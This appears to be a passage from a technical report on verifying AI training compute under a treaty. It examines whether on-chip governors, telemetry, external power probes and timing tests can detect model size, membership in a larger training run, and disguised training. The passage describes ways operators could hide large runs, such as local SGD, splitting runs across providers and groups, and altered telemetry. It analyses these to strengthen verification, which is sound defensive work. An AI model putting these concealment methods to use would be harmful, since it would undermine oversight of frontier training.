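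The shard does set a lower limit, since a model can't be smaller than one of its parts. If a treaty banned models above 2 billion weights, a reliable count of 3.2 billion on one chip would prove a violation, provided the weights all belonged to one model. A limit in the hundreds of billions is far above what one chip would normally hold during training, so such proof would almost never be available where it mattered.

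### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which have both a total size and an active size. The feed-forward part of a layer in such a model consists of many alternative networks, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. The total size determines the memory the model needs, and the much smaller active size determines the computation per token. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models that Rahman and Tajdari ran for inference, has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion for each token.

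The method based on memory traffic measures the active size if the chips process one token at a time. With more tokens, the measurement changes. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in most layers. If tokens chose their experts independently and evenly, the share of experts that a batch of *b* tokens would use is

1 − (1 − 8/256)ᵇ

This share is 3% for one token and 96% for 100 tokens. The bytes read in each pass would therefore rise from an amount that suggests 37 billion weights to one that suggests nearly 671 billion, depending only on how many users the service had at that moment. The drafters of a treaty that limited size would have to specify which of the two they meant, and the governor would need the batch size to estimate either.

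Developers also spread the experts over many chips, which is called expert parallelism. DeepSeek trained V3 with 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips. Each chip therefore held 4 of the 256 experts in a layer, for about four of the model's 61 layers. Model size is harder to infer here than with Llama 3's split, because a chip's work also varies with which experts the tokens are routed to. A chip could have a low operation count because its shard is small or because few tokens were routed to its experts.

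### Estimates from the finished service

An outsider who queries a model through its public interface has one advantage over a governor on a chip, because all the model's shards contribute to the answer. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimated the architecture of 32 open models using only the probability reported for each generated token and the service's response time. They could check their estimates against the true figures, which the models' developers had published.

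Their estimate of the layer width was off by 23% on average. It was exact for 4 of the 32 models and within 10% for 12. Given an accurate width, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, a 53% error would mean an estimate of 47 or 153 billion. This is much less precise than the 25% margin in Wave's tests, but it applies to the whole model. A governor on one of Llama 3's chips would have been wrong by a factor of 128 if it had mistaken its shard for the whole model.

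Ellis and colleagues found that the method needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of weights. They also describe an approach by another researcher, who asks a model obscure factual questions that it could answer only from memory. Storing more facts takes more weights, so the model's score indicates its size once the questions have been calibrated on open models. Either test could supplement what a governor measures, but both require access to a running model. A developer that trained a model in secret would have no reason to provide that access.

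## Whether a chip can tell that it belongs to a larger training run

Existing thresholds limit the computation used to train a model, not the model's size, and a single chip contributes very little of that computation. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 800 years.

Ten thousand chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would together reach a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. Each would have performed 10²¹ operations, as would a chip that spent the same 29 days training a small model alone. A perfect operation counter would therefore give the same reading on both chips, even though the large run would have reached the threshold and the small run only a ten-thousandth of it.

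The regulated quantity is a total across all the chips in a run, and no single chip measures that total. A governor would need to determine whether its chip is exchanging gradients with others, how many others there are, which run they are working on, and how long they work on it. Its main evidence is the data the chip sends and receives.

### How chips exchange data

Chips that train a model together usually communicate through collective operations, in which every chip in a group takes part. Many developers use the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library (NCCL) for this. The library's documentation page *Collective Operations* defines the four operations most relevant here. In the table, *N* is the number of chips in the group and *D* is the size of the full array. The last column uses factors from NVIDIA's test software, which a user quotes in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What is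 the busBW in nccl-tests?*

| Exchange | What each chip has afterwards | Common use | Data each chip sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | The sum of all the chips' arrays | Adding up gradients | 2(*N* − 1)/*N* · *D* |
| Reduce-scatter | One piece of that sum | Adding up gradients when each chip keeps only its share | (*N* − 1)/*N* · *D* |
| All-gather | Every chip's piece, in order | Collecting weights that the chips store in pieces | (*N* − 1)/*N* · *D* |
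| All-to-all | A different piece from every chip | Sending tokens to experts | (*N* − 1)/*N* · *D* |

A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather has the same result as an all-reduce, which explains why the all-reduce factor is twice as large.

These exchanges also occur outside training, so an all-reduce alone doesn't prove that a chip is training. *In-Network Collective Operations* (Hoefler, Khalilov and colleagues, 2026) describes data parallelism as a training method in which copies of a model use all-reduce to average their gradients. But tensor parallelism, which developers use for both training and inference, also uses all-reduce to combine partial results.

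A governor at the chip's boundary could record how much data the chip sent and received, when it did so, and which device was at the other end of each link. The timing gives some information about the rest of the group, because every chip has to take part in the exchange and the others wait if one is late. A wait shows that the chip depends on at least one other. The length of the wait depends on the slowest chip, so it doesn't show how many chips are waiting.

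### The ring all-reduce

NCCL often arranges the chips in a ring, where each chip sends only to the next one and receives only from the previous one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying NCCL*, worked out the procedure from the library's source code. The chips divide the data into *N* segments, and each chip goes through 2*N* − 1 steps:

1. It sends one segment of its own data.
2. For *N* − 2 steps, it receives a partial sum, adds its own numbers for that segment and sends the result on.
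3. It receives one more partial sum, adds its own numbers to complete it, keeps the result and sends it on.
4. For *N* − 2 steps, it receives a completed segment, keeps a copy and sends it on.
5. It receives the last completed segment.

The chip sends a segment of size *D*/*N* in every step except the last, so in total it sends

2(*N* − 1) · *D*/*N* = 2(*N* − 1)/*N* · *D*

A model with 8 billion weights has 16 GB of gradients in 16-bit numbers. If each chip held a full copy of the model, an all-reduce of those gradients would look like this to one chip:

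| Chips in the ring | Data sent, relative to *D* | Data sent | Segments sent | Size of a segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.75 | 28.0 GB | 14 | 2 GB |
| 128 | 1.98 | 31.75 GB | 254 | 125 MB |
| 16,384 | 1.9999 | 31.998 GB | 32,766 | 0.98 MB |

The number of chips grows 128-fold from the second row to the third, while the data sent grows by less than 1%. If *r* is the data sent divided by *D*, a governor could in principle calculate

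*N* = 2 / (2 − *r*)

but when *r* is close to 2, a tiny error in it changes the answer enormously. Even small groups could cause trouble. One of NCCL's three transfer protocols adds 8 bytes of flags to every 120 bytes of data, so that the receiver knows when the data is ready. With 8 chips, a counter that included the flags would raise *r* from 1.75 to 1.87, and the formula would give 15 chips.

The number and size of the segments both change by a factor of more than 2,000 between 8 chips and 16,384, but NCCL would mostly obscure this difference because it moves data through buffers of fixed size. Under the protocol NCCL normally chooses for large transfers, each piece is at most 512 KiB, so a 2 GB segment would travel as about 3,800 pieces and a 0.98 MB segment as two. Most pieces would be about the same size in both runs, and their number would depend almost entirely on the total volume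 of data.

The order of operations inside the chip is a better clue. For each set of segments, the communication kernel performs *N* − 1 additions on incoming data and then *N* − 1 plain copies, so a governor that could observe these operations could count them to find *N*. A meter on the link would register the same traffic for an addition as for a copy.

### Trees and switches that add

NCCL can also arrange the servers in a tree. Partial sums travel up the tree to a root, and the finished sum travels back down. Hu and colleagues found that rings were faster for large amounts of data and trees for small ones. NCCL normally chooses between rings and trees while the program runs.

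A tree hides the number of chips at least as well as a ring. NCCL builds two trees, sends half the data through each, and arranges the servers so that each has others below it in at most one tree. In that tree, a server with two others below it sends half the data up and half to each of the two, for a total of 1.5*D*. In the other tree, it only sends half the data up. It therefore sends 2*D* in all, whether there are 100 servers or 10,000, apart from small differences at the roots and edges.

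Within a server, the tree becomes a chain. *Snoopie* (2026), which presents a tool for displaying traffic between GPUs, shows an all-reduce on eight GPUs with each method. All eight carried almost the same traffic with the ring, but the first and last carried less than the others with the tree. A GPU's traffic could therefore suggest its position in the chain, but not how many other servers are connected to that chain.

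The time an exchange takes depends on the number of chips. At 6 microseconds per hop, the rough figure that Hu and colleagues give for NCCL's large-transfer protocol, a ring of 16,384 chips would need at least 0.2 seconds to exchange even a tiny amount of data. A tree with the same number of chips, eight in each of 2,048 servers, has about 11 levels. Including the chains inside the servers, the data makes about 36 hops up and down the tree, which takes 0.2 milliseconds. Doubling the number of servers would add two hops, or 12 microseconds, a difference that ordinary network congestion could easily hide.

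Some networks have the switches do the additions, a feature NVIDIA sells as SHARP. Each chip sends its data to a switch, which adds the data from several chips and passes the sum to the next switch. The switches then send the final sum back. Each chip sends *D* and receives *D*, about half as much as with a ring, and the amount doesn't depend on *N*. The chip doesn't exchange data directly with other chips, so a governor that listed the chip's partners might list only a switch.

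Hoefler and colleagues name several obstacles to wider use of switches that add up gradients, including precision. If the gradients have 8 bits, their partial sums need more, and sending these longer numbers between switches could cancel the saving in traffic. Switches also can't do much for all-to-all exchanges, which involve no addition. A governor is therefore likely to encounter rings, trees and adding switches, perhaps within the same run, and would have to identify which one produced its readings.

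### Signs of a gradient exchange

The sizes of exchanges can help a governor tell gradients from the partial results of tensor parallelism. For the layer of 8,192 × 8,192 weights described earlier, the gradient is 134 MB in 16-bit numbers regardless of how many tokens are in the batch. The layer's output grows with the number of tokens, from 0.5 MB when generating text for 32 users to 67 MB for 4,096 tokens and 134 MB for 8,192. A single exchange of 134 MB could therefore be either, but exchanges that stay the same size while the batch changes are probably gradients. A governor with access to memory could also check whether the chip uses the result to change the weights.

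Most of the experimental evidence on groups of chips comes from Rahman and Tajdari, who used servers with up to eight GPUs. Their collection included 72 training runs in which each GPU held a copy of the model and 152 in which one model was split across the GPUs. Four of the disguises also used several GPUs. One mixed training with a larger amount of inference, and another did the same but staggered the work so that traffic between the GPUs was spread out over time.

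A classifier trained only on undisguised work recognised 72% of the staggered training and 87 to 94% of the unstaggered mixture. After also training on the other disguises, it recognised 100% and 99.6% respectively, though it had still not seen the disguise being tested. This is encouraging for a verifier, since spreading out the traffic did not hide the training from a classifier that had seen other disguises.

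But the classifier only had to detect whether a GPU was training. Rahman and Tajdari did not test whether it could distinguish a GPU training alone from one training in a group, or a group of two from a group of eight. A governor with the same ability could detect that its chip was training, but could not determine whether the whole run was 10,000 times larger than the chip's share.

The experiments also provide little evidence of how the signals change in a run that spans many servers. Rahman and Tajdari expect large-scale training to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication, but they expect evasion to work differently when the traffic travels between servers. Their nine readings include PCIe but not NVLink. Gradients can travel over NVLink inside an eight-GPU server, but to leave it they have to pass through a network card, which Hu and colleagues say can read the GPU's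 memory directly over PCIe. The PCIe reading might therefore register exchanges in a larger run that it missed in the small experiments. Confirming this would require readings from a real run on thousands of chips.

### Counting the other chips

The communication kernel must switch from adding to copying at a point that depends on the group's size, so that size must be available on the chip. Hu and colleagues explain that NCCL gives each chip a rank between 0 and *N* − 1 when it sets up a group, and that the kernel loads a description of the group into fast memory before it starts. A governor that read this description would get the number of chips without inferring it from traffic.

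That number comes from the operator's software and describes only one group. NVIDIA's documentation lists functions that split a group, shrink it or add members to it. A chip in a large run normally belongs to several groups at once. In Meta's run on 16,384 GPUs, eight chips shared each layer and 128 chips held copies of the same shard. Multiplying those two numbers by the 16 pipeline stages gives the full 16,384. A chip in the middle of the pipeline needs to exchange data directly only with the stages before and after its own.

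A developer can also calculate the same sum with smaller groups. NVIDIA mentions such hierarchical all-reduce operations as a way to reduce delays in large systems. Suppose 16,384 chips form a grid of 128 rows and 128 columns, and each chip has *D* bytes of gradients. The chips in each row first perform a reduce-scatter, which leaves each with a piece of size *D*/128. The chips in each column then perform an all-reduce on their pieces, and finally each row performs an all-gather. One chip sends

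(127/128) · *D* + 2 · (127/128) · (*D*/128) + (127/128) · *D* = 2 · (16,383/16,384) · *D*

This is exactly the same amount as in a single ring of 16,384 chips, and the result is the same apart from rounding. But no chip belongs to a group of more than 128. A governor that reported the largest group it found would understate the size of the run by a factor of 128, even though the operator had done nothing unusual.

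The result of the exchange does not identify the participants either. NVIDIA's *Operations*, an older documentation page, describes all-reduce as "rank-agnostic", meaning that reordering the chips doesn't affect the outcome.

If a governor could read the gradients themselves, it would have one clue that regrouping doesn't remove. Each chip's gradient combines a part common to all the chips with random noise from its own batch of data, and averaging over *N* chips divides the variance of the noise by *N*. Suppose the noise in one chip's gradient is 1,000 times as large as the common part, measured by squared length. By the same measure, the chip's own gradient would be about 8 times as large as the average over 8 chips, 114 times as large as the average over 128 and 943 times as large as the average over 16,384. But the ratio can't exceed 1,001, so this estimate of the number of chips also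 becomes unreliable for very large groups. The governor would also need an estimate of the noise level, which changes during training and with the batch size.

All-to-all exchanges might give a firmer lower limit on the number of chips in the run. If a layer's experts are spread over 64 chips and each chip sends tokens directly to all the others, a governor will detect 63 partners. But software can relay the tokens so that each chip has fewer direct partners, and the group of chips holding the experts is again only part of the run.

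### Training with rare exchanges

In the cases described so far, the chips exchange gradients at every update. Developers can already reduce this traffic through gradient accumulation. If the chips run eight small batches before each exchange, they communicate an eighth as much for the same number of operations.

Local stochastic gradient descent, usually shortened to local SGD, reduces it much further. The developer divides the chips into *M* groups and gives each a copy of the same weights. Each group trains its copy on different data for *H* steps without contacting the others. The groups then average their weights,

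*w* ← (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₘ) / *M*

and start again from the average. Some versions treat the average change as a gradient and pass it to a second optimizer. The method has a legitimate use, because it lets a developer combine chips in distant data centers whose connections are too slow for an exchange at every step.

In the earlier example of a model with 8 billion weights, now with one chip in each group and a step every second, each chip would send up to 32 GB per step if the groups exchanged at every step. With local SGD and *H* = 500, it sends 32 GB once every 500 steps, an average of 64 MB per step. Each exchange takes 0.64 seconds at 50 GB a second, and one happens about every eight minutes. A five-second observation at a random time has about a 1% chance of including any part of an exchange, and a 30-second observation has about a 6% chance.

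For the rest of the time, activity on the chip looks the same as if it were training a small model alone. A governor can still recognise training, because the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update all continue. But it no longer has the regular traffic, the waits for other chips or the list of partners as evidence that the chip belongs to a larger run.

The developer could avoid collective operations altogether by having each chip save its weights to a file, averaging the files on an ordinary computer, and loading the result onto each chip. To a governor, this would look like a run that saves a checkpoint and later resumes from one. A governor that compared hashes would detect that the loaded weights differ from the saved ones, but it couldn't determine whether they came from two other chips or ten thousand. Compute accounting deals with this case by requiring a signed log for the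 loaded weights.

Large models limit how much of the communication a developer can remove. A chip that holds only a shard of the model has to exchange data with the other shards during every step, even if the developer averages weights only every 500 steps. With Meta's split, one copy of the model needs 128 chips. A governor with detailed information on all its groups might therefore estimate the run at 128 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, those chips would take about six years to reach 10²⁵ operations, but a hundred such groups that occasionally averaged their weights would take 23 days.

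The copies drift apart between averages, so the developer may need more computation to get an equally good model. For a developer who has fast connections and only wants to hide a run, the appeal of local SGD would depend largely on how much extra computation it needs to train a model near the threshold on thousands of chips.

### Chips that join and leave

Even if a chip could identify all the other chips currently in its run, it could not determine the run's total computation, because runs last for weeks and the chips in them change. Developers replace chips that fail, and an operator with 30,000 chips could also split a run among three groups of 10,000, moving the weights to the next group every ten days. After 30 days the run would have passed 10²⁵ operations, but each chip would have performed only about 3.5 × 10²⁰.

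Each governor in this example would record a group of 10,000 chips and about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the true total. To connect the three periods, somebody has to know that the second group's starting weights were the first group's final weights. The exchanges within each period don't include that information.

Conversely, a governor could count two runs as one and overstate the total. If a chip works on one model for ten days and then on another with the same architecture, its kernels, groups and traffic may be identical in both periods.

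### Evidence from beyond the chip

An observer can determine whether a chip belongs to a larger training run by combining information from many chips, monitoring the network between them, or tracing their weights to a common training record.

The designs for signed facts described earlier would let each governor verify the identity of each device it exchanges data with. In a ring of four chips A, B, C and D, A's record would show that it sent data to B and received data from D. A verifier with all four records could see that the links form a closed loop. In a ring of 16,384 chips, each record still lists only two partners, so the verifier needs nearly all the records to establish the ring's size. If two neighbouring chips supply no record, the verifier can't rule out any number of other chips between them.

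Switches that add data together would complicate this, because each chip would have a record only of its exchange with a switch. The switch would have to sign a list of the devices whose data it had added. NVIDIA says the third generation of SHARP can work on several AI jobs at the same time, so the list would also have to keep the jobs separate. Otherwise the verifier might treat unrelated runs that used the same switch as one run.

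A verifier who monitored the switches could count chips without relying on their governors. In ordinary data-parallel training, thousands of connections carry similar amounts of data at the same time, once per update. Encryption would hide the contents but not this pattern. Monitoring only the main network would miss traffic that stays within a rack on NVLink, though an inventory of the racks might let the verifier correct the count. Local SGD would make the bursts rarer, but if thousands of chips each sent 32 GB every eight minutes, an afternoon of monitoring would probably reveal them. The pattern would be much weaker if the chips saved their weights to storage at different times. If a run were spread over several sites, the verifier would need to monitor each of them.

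A chip's weights can also link it to other chips in the same run. By NVIDIA's definition, an all-reduce leaves every chip with the same sum. If copies of a model start from the same weights and apply the same update, their weights stay identical, and hashes taken after the same update should match. In Meta's larger run, up to 128 chips would then have the same hash for each shard. Shavit's snapshots happen at random times, so most of their hashes would come from different updates and would not match directly. The operator's training transcript connects them, because it has to account for the weights at each of those times. It also covers chips that joined for only part of the run, unlike a list of current partners.

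All of this works only for chips the verifier knows about, so Shavit's proposal includes monitoring the chip supply chain to prevent an operator from secretly acquiring more chips and then understating how many it has. Rahman and Tajdari discuss a related trick called compute structuring, in which a developer splits a run among several cloud providers so that no provider's share reaches the reporting threshold. They cite Seferis and Fist's argument that regulators could detect this, provided each provider can reliably classify the work on its own GPUs.

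However, adding up the chips that seem to be training would not be enough to identify a large training run. Suppose that 100,000 chips do only inference, each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mislabels 3.06% of their windows, as it did in its tests. After about 95 days, the windows labelled as training would contain 10²⁵ operations. To distinguish these chips from a real training run at the 10²⁵ threshold, a verifier would need evidence that the chips had worked on the same weights.

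## How far a chip's readings can be trusted

A verdict about a chip can be wrong because the governor misclassifies accurate readings, for example by labelling an ordinary chatbot service as training, or because the readings themselves are false. In the second case, even a sound classification method gives the wrong verdict, because the readings match work the chip isn't doing. A better classifier makes misclassification rarer but doesn't help against false readings.

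### Telemetry that the operator controls

A power reading passes through several stages before it reaches a verifier. A sensor measures the power, the chip's firmware collects the value, and the driver makes it available through NVML. A monitoring program on the host computer then requests it and sends it over the network. NVIDIA supplies the firmware, but whoever runs the computer controls most of the later stages. This control is routine, and NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*, for example, describes a setting that lets an administrator give other users access to a GPU's performance counters.

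Rahman and Tajdari consider two adversaries, a cloud customer and a hardware operator. The customer controls only the programs it runs on rented GPUs, and the cloud company reads the telemetry, so the readings are as trustworthy as the company. The operator controls all the software on the machine, so it could change the readings without changing the work. Under a treaty, where the operator is the suspect, this makes its readings weak evidence. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that no improvement to the classifier could solve this problem.

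Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that their result depends on three protections:

1. A tamper-resistant reading path. The monitoring program has to get each value from a source that the operator's software can't alter, such as a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware.
2. Signed telemetry. The readings carry a signature made with a key built into the hardware. They are also tied to a fresh random number, so that old readings can't pass as new ones.
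3. Verified monitoring software. The hardware has to confirm that the monitoring program, including its classifier, is the approved version.

A system needs a valid signature on a reading, but it also needs assurance that nobody altered the reading before the hardware signed it and that nobody has replaced the program that interprets it.

The protections also don't show that the sensor is accurate, and checking that requires a second instrument. Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to measure wall power and compared it with the value predicted from the GPU's own reading. The two typically differed by 38 W for ordinary work and by 62 W across all 49 workloads, most of which were disguised training. The gap grew partly because some disguises kept the host's processor busy, which the plug registered but the GPU's telemetry didn't capture. A wall meter could therefore expose a GPU reading that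 was wrong by hundreds of watts, but probably not a small error.

### Confidential computing and performance counters

NVIDIA's confidential computing, its version of the trusted execution environment, is the closest existing product to these protections. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a key fused into the GPU proves the chip's identity, the GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware then signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, so a remote party can check the software before trusting it.

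A process called attestation could confirm that the approved monitoring program was running. It would provide much less information about the workload, because the same general-purpose software can train a model or run one.

Confidential computing also removes some of the readings a governor might want. According to ACM Queue, the H100's hardware disables all GPU performance counters in this mode. NVIDIA's stated reason is that an attacker could use them to learn about the protected work. A separate developer mode, CC DevTools, supports performance debugging, and the attestation report shows when it is on. A verifier could insist on the developer mode, but that would bring back the risk that led NVIDIA to disable the counters. The slower power and temperature readings may remain available in the protected mode, since they aren't performance counters in this sense.

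The conflict arises because the product is designed to protect a customer's data from the machine's owner, while a treaty would need to protect a verifier's measurements from the owner, who may also be the customer. A future chip could keep its counters on and let only approved firmware read them, but NVIDIA would have to design it that way.

Everyone relying on this system also has to trust NVIDIA, which may be difficult for a state that regards the United States as a rival. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, call the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and had to reconstruct its design before examining its security. Monfared and colleagues add that researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections in Intel and AMD processors, and that NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from those its system is meant to withstand.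 A treaty verifier would have to account for such attacks, because the operator has the chips in its own building.

### Inside the chip or outside it

An external probe relies much less on the chip maker but provides far fewer kinds of information. The table compares today's telemetry, a future governor and two external instruments.

| | Telemetry software today | Governor inside the chip | Probe on a GPU's power cable | Meter on a data center's supply |
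|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Nine NVML readings | Potentially also counters, memory traffic and links | One: changes in current | One: total power |
| Samples per second | 1 in Rahman and Tajdari's tests | Potentially very many | 10 million (Gargiulo and Kulp) or 200,000 (Kimpson) | About 10 |
| Physical access | None | Inspections for tampering | Installation at each GPU and probably continuous monitoring on site | Installation at each site |
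| Whom the verifier must trust | The operator | The chip maker and the tampering inspectors | The probe's maker and installers | The meter's maker and installers |

Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the probe would need its own protection against tampering, and regulation to permit its use. It would also need careful calibration. Kimpson notes that a probe on the auxiliary power cable misses the current that the GPU draws through its PCIe slot. Kimpson's recorder also had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to measure correctly, so they showed up as false low-frequency signals. These signals had little effect on training recordings but may have dominated the idle ones, where the current was small. A verifier who changed recorders might therefore have to reset the alarm threshold, even without any tampering.

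The operator has to trust the verifier too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which physical signals revealed a network's architecture and weights. Sampling these signals more slowly should reveal less, and it reduced their classifier's accuracy only slightly.

External readings can also be useful without classifying the workload. Kimpson and colleagues use power draw to set an upper limit on how much hidden computation of any type could have taken place. They report that this limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work.

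### Timing tests that trust neither chip nor host

Monfared and colleagues asked in February 2026 what a verifier could learn if neither the host computer nor the GPU could be trusted. In their design, an outside challenger sends the GPU a task, checks the answer and times the response, without using the chip's own counters. A chip busy with other work should take longer. They built four tests.

The first is a proof-of-work puzzle, which the GPU can solve only by trial and error. It has to find an input whose hash falls below a target value. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the search takes 1/*p* attempts on average, but the time for a single puzzle varies a great deal. The times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average over *n* puzzles has a relative error of about

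1/√*n*

and the challenger needs about 100 puzzles to measure the chip's speed to within 10%.

The second test, a verifiable delay function, is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result. Its timing is much more regular. The GPU runs many chains at once on its general-purpose cores.

The third uses matrix multiplication to occupy the tensor cores. The challenger can check the answer cheaply with Freivalds' algorithm. To test whether *C* = *AB*, it picks a random vector *v* and checks whether

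*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*

apart from rounding. For the matrices in the experiment, 32,768 numbers on each side, the multiplication takes 7 × 10¹³ operations. Five rounds of checking take about 3 × 10¹⁰, roughly 2,000 times fewer. With random vectors of zeros and ones, each round misses a wrong answer at most half the time, so five rounds miss it at most 3% of the time.

The fourth test checks what is in the GPU's memory. The challenger fills part of the memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a hash that depends on that data. If the data has moved to the host's memory, the GPU has to fetch it over the much slower PCIe connection. With 60 GB of data on an H100, fetching it added more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect.

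Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzle and delay tests on an NVIDIA T4, and the matrix and memory tests on an H100, while language models of different sizes ran on the same chips. The models slowed the responses, and larger models generally slowed them more. The largest, with 72 billion weights, didn't fit in the GPU's memory alongside the test data and pushed some of that data out, which lengthened the response.

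The three computing tests ran continuously, so they used extra power and slowed the language models. The memory test needed little power and barely slowed the models, but it took up 60 GB of the 80 GB of memory on an H100. An operator who took part would lose most of the chip's capacity for large models.

These tests indicate how busy a chip is, not what it is doing. Rahman and Tajdari say their study is about detecting training, but the competing jobs were language models running inference, and no test tried to separate them from training. Comparing the results might show whether the tensor cores or the general-purpose cores are busier, but training and inference both use the tensor cores heavily. The tests might be more useful for verifying idle time, which some forms of compute accounting require.

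A chip's readings need more work before they can be trusted. Monfared and colleagues didn't measure how often their method raises false alarms or misses activity, and they left formal thresholds for future research. They also proposed using small rounding differences to identify the GPU that answered, but these identify the GPU model, not the individual chip.

### False alarms across 100,000 chips

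When the readings are genuine, errors of classification still matter because a treaty would cover so many chips. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the classifier wrongly labelled 3.06% of the windows that contained no training. If a verifier took one 30-second window from each of 100,000 honest chips, that rate would give

100,000 × 0.0306 = 3,060 false flags.

This is an illustrative extrapolation, because the rate applies to windows from a particular mix of test workloads, not to chips in commercial use. The effect on the meaning of a flag is more general. In the tests, 97% of the windows labelled as training really were training, largely because most of the runs were training. Suppose instead that only 100 of the 100,000 chips are training and that the classifier detects 98.9% of them, as it did in the tests. The share of flags that are correct is then

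(100 × 0.989) / (100 × 0.989 + 99,900 × 0.0306) ≈ 3%.

The classifier is as good as before, but about 97% of its flags would be false alarms.

Kimpson's continuous monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Across 100,000 chips, one alarm per 8.8 hours would be

100,000 × 24 / 8.8 ≈ 273,000 alarms a day.

If each alarm took ten minutes to check, checking a day's alarms would take about 5,700 people working eight-hour days. This estimate is only illustrative and very uncertain, because it rests on a single alarm on a single GPU. If alarms occur at random, the data are compatible with between about 7,000 and 1.5 million alarms a day. The alarm came while the GPU was idle, so the estimate is even less reliable for chips that are serving users.

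A verifier could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but would generally miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives the probability that a window of readings comes from training. They suggest that a regulator might flag at a low probability to catch every run, while a cloud company might choose a higher one to avoid disturbing customers. In Kimpson's tests, though, the monitor still caught all 188 episodes of time-shared training when the intended share of flagged windows varied from 1% to 10%.

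Kimpson's 8.8 hours, about a third of one chip-day, are far too short a test to show that a monitor is good enough for a large fleet. If a verifier could handle ten false alarms a day from 100,000 chips, each chip could cause only one every 10,000 days on average. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the verifier would need about 30,000 chip-days of honest work without an alarm, for example 1,000 chips for a month.

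### Repeated observation and shared errors

Repeating the observation can help a great deal if the errors are independent. Under the three-of-five rule that Kimpson's monitor uses, with *p* = 0.0306 for each window, independent errors would cause a false alarm with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ ≈ 0.027%

or about 27 chips in 100,000 instead of 3,060.

But false alarms on one chip, like missed detections, are not independent. In the extreme case, 3.06% of chips run a service that the classifier always mislabels, and the classifier makes no errors on the other chips. The classifier then flags the same 3,060 chips however long the verifier waits.

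Statisticians describe the intermediate cases with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If every pair of windows has the same correlation, *n* windows carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent windows. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth only about ten independent windows, and a year of observation would add almost nothing.

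Kimpson's recordings suggest that shared errors are common. The signature check flagged only 5 of 850 windows of declared text generation, but each was the first window of its run, which suggests that something about starting up triggered the check. It flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. The classifier labelled all of Kimpson's declared prefill as training, and repeating the readings would not correct that error.

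Combining results from many chips has similar benefits and limits. Among 10,000 honest chips, one round of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would give 306 false flags on average. If errors were independent, the standard deviation would be about 17. If 500 of the chips were training, the total would rise by about 480, which is 28 standard deviations and easy to detect. If the errors had a correlation of only 0.01 between chips, the standard deviation would be about 173, and the same rise would be less than three standard deviations. Chips in one data center often run the same service and software, so some correlation is likely.

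A single meter for a whole site measures all of its chips together. At the false-alarm rate in the data-center simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, ten sites holding 100,000 chips between them would produce about one false alarm every 100 days. However, the main workload in the simulation accounted for 90% of the site's peak computing power, so the result provides little evidence about a smaller run hidden among other jobs. Legitimate work with a rhythm like training's would also set off the meter every time.

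Rahman and Tajdari recommend monitoring at the chip, cluster and facility levels because an operator would have to evade all of them at once. Combining levels can also reduce false alarms, but only if the levels fail for different reasons. An unfamiliar pattern of inference might trigger false alarms from both a chip's power sensor and a building's power meter. Network traffic or a signed record of the weights would be a more independent check.

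### Other chips, other software and larger clusters

All the chip-level results come from NVIDIA hardware. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier transferred well between NVIDIA models, but they didn't test it on AMD or Huawei chips, Google's TPUs, or Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia. A verifier would need to find equivalent readings on those chips and probably collect new examples.

The evidence for external probes is narrower, because Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each used a single H200 hosted by the same company, Amodo Design, and their recordings may come from the same card. Nobody has shown that two H200s running the same program produce signals similar enough to share one reference. Manufacturing differences, cooling and the power supply could affect the current.

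Software may cause more trouble than hardware because it changes more often. Rahman and Tajdari implemented their disguises in PyTorch and did not test custom kernels. None of the studies measured error rates after an update to the driver, the framework or the serving software. An update could change kernel timing or the chip's power management on thousands of machines overnight. A signature check would then raise alarms on all of them at once, and a verifier would have to decide whether to record a new reference.

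The largest gap in the evidence is on frontier clusters, since Rahman and Tajdari tested no more than eight GPUs. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which overheating chips, busy processors and congested networks slowed training by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shifted training speed by another 1 to 2%. In their simulation, detectors that looked for a fixed rhythm failed once the rhythm drifted, but one that tracked the drift still worked. A signature recorded over a few minutes on eight well-cooled GPUs might therefore not match the same program on 10,000, and only recordings from a real cluster of that size could show whether it does.
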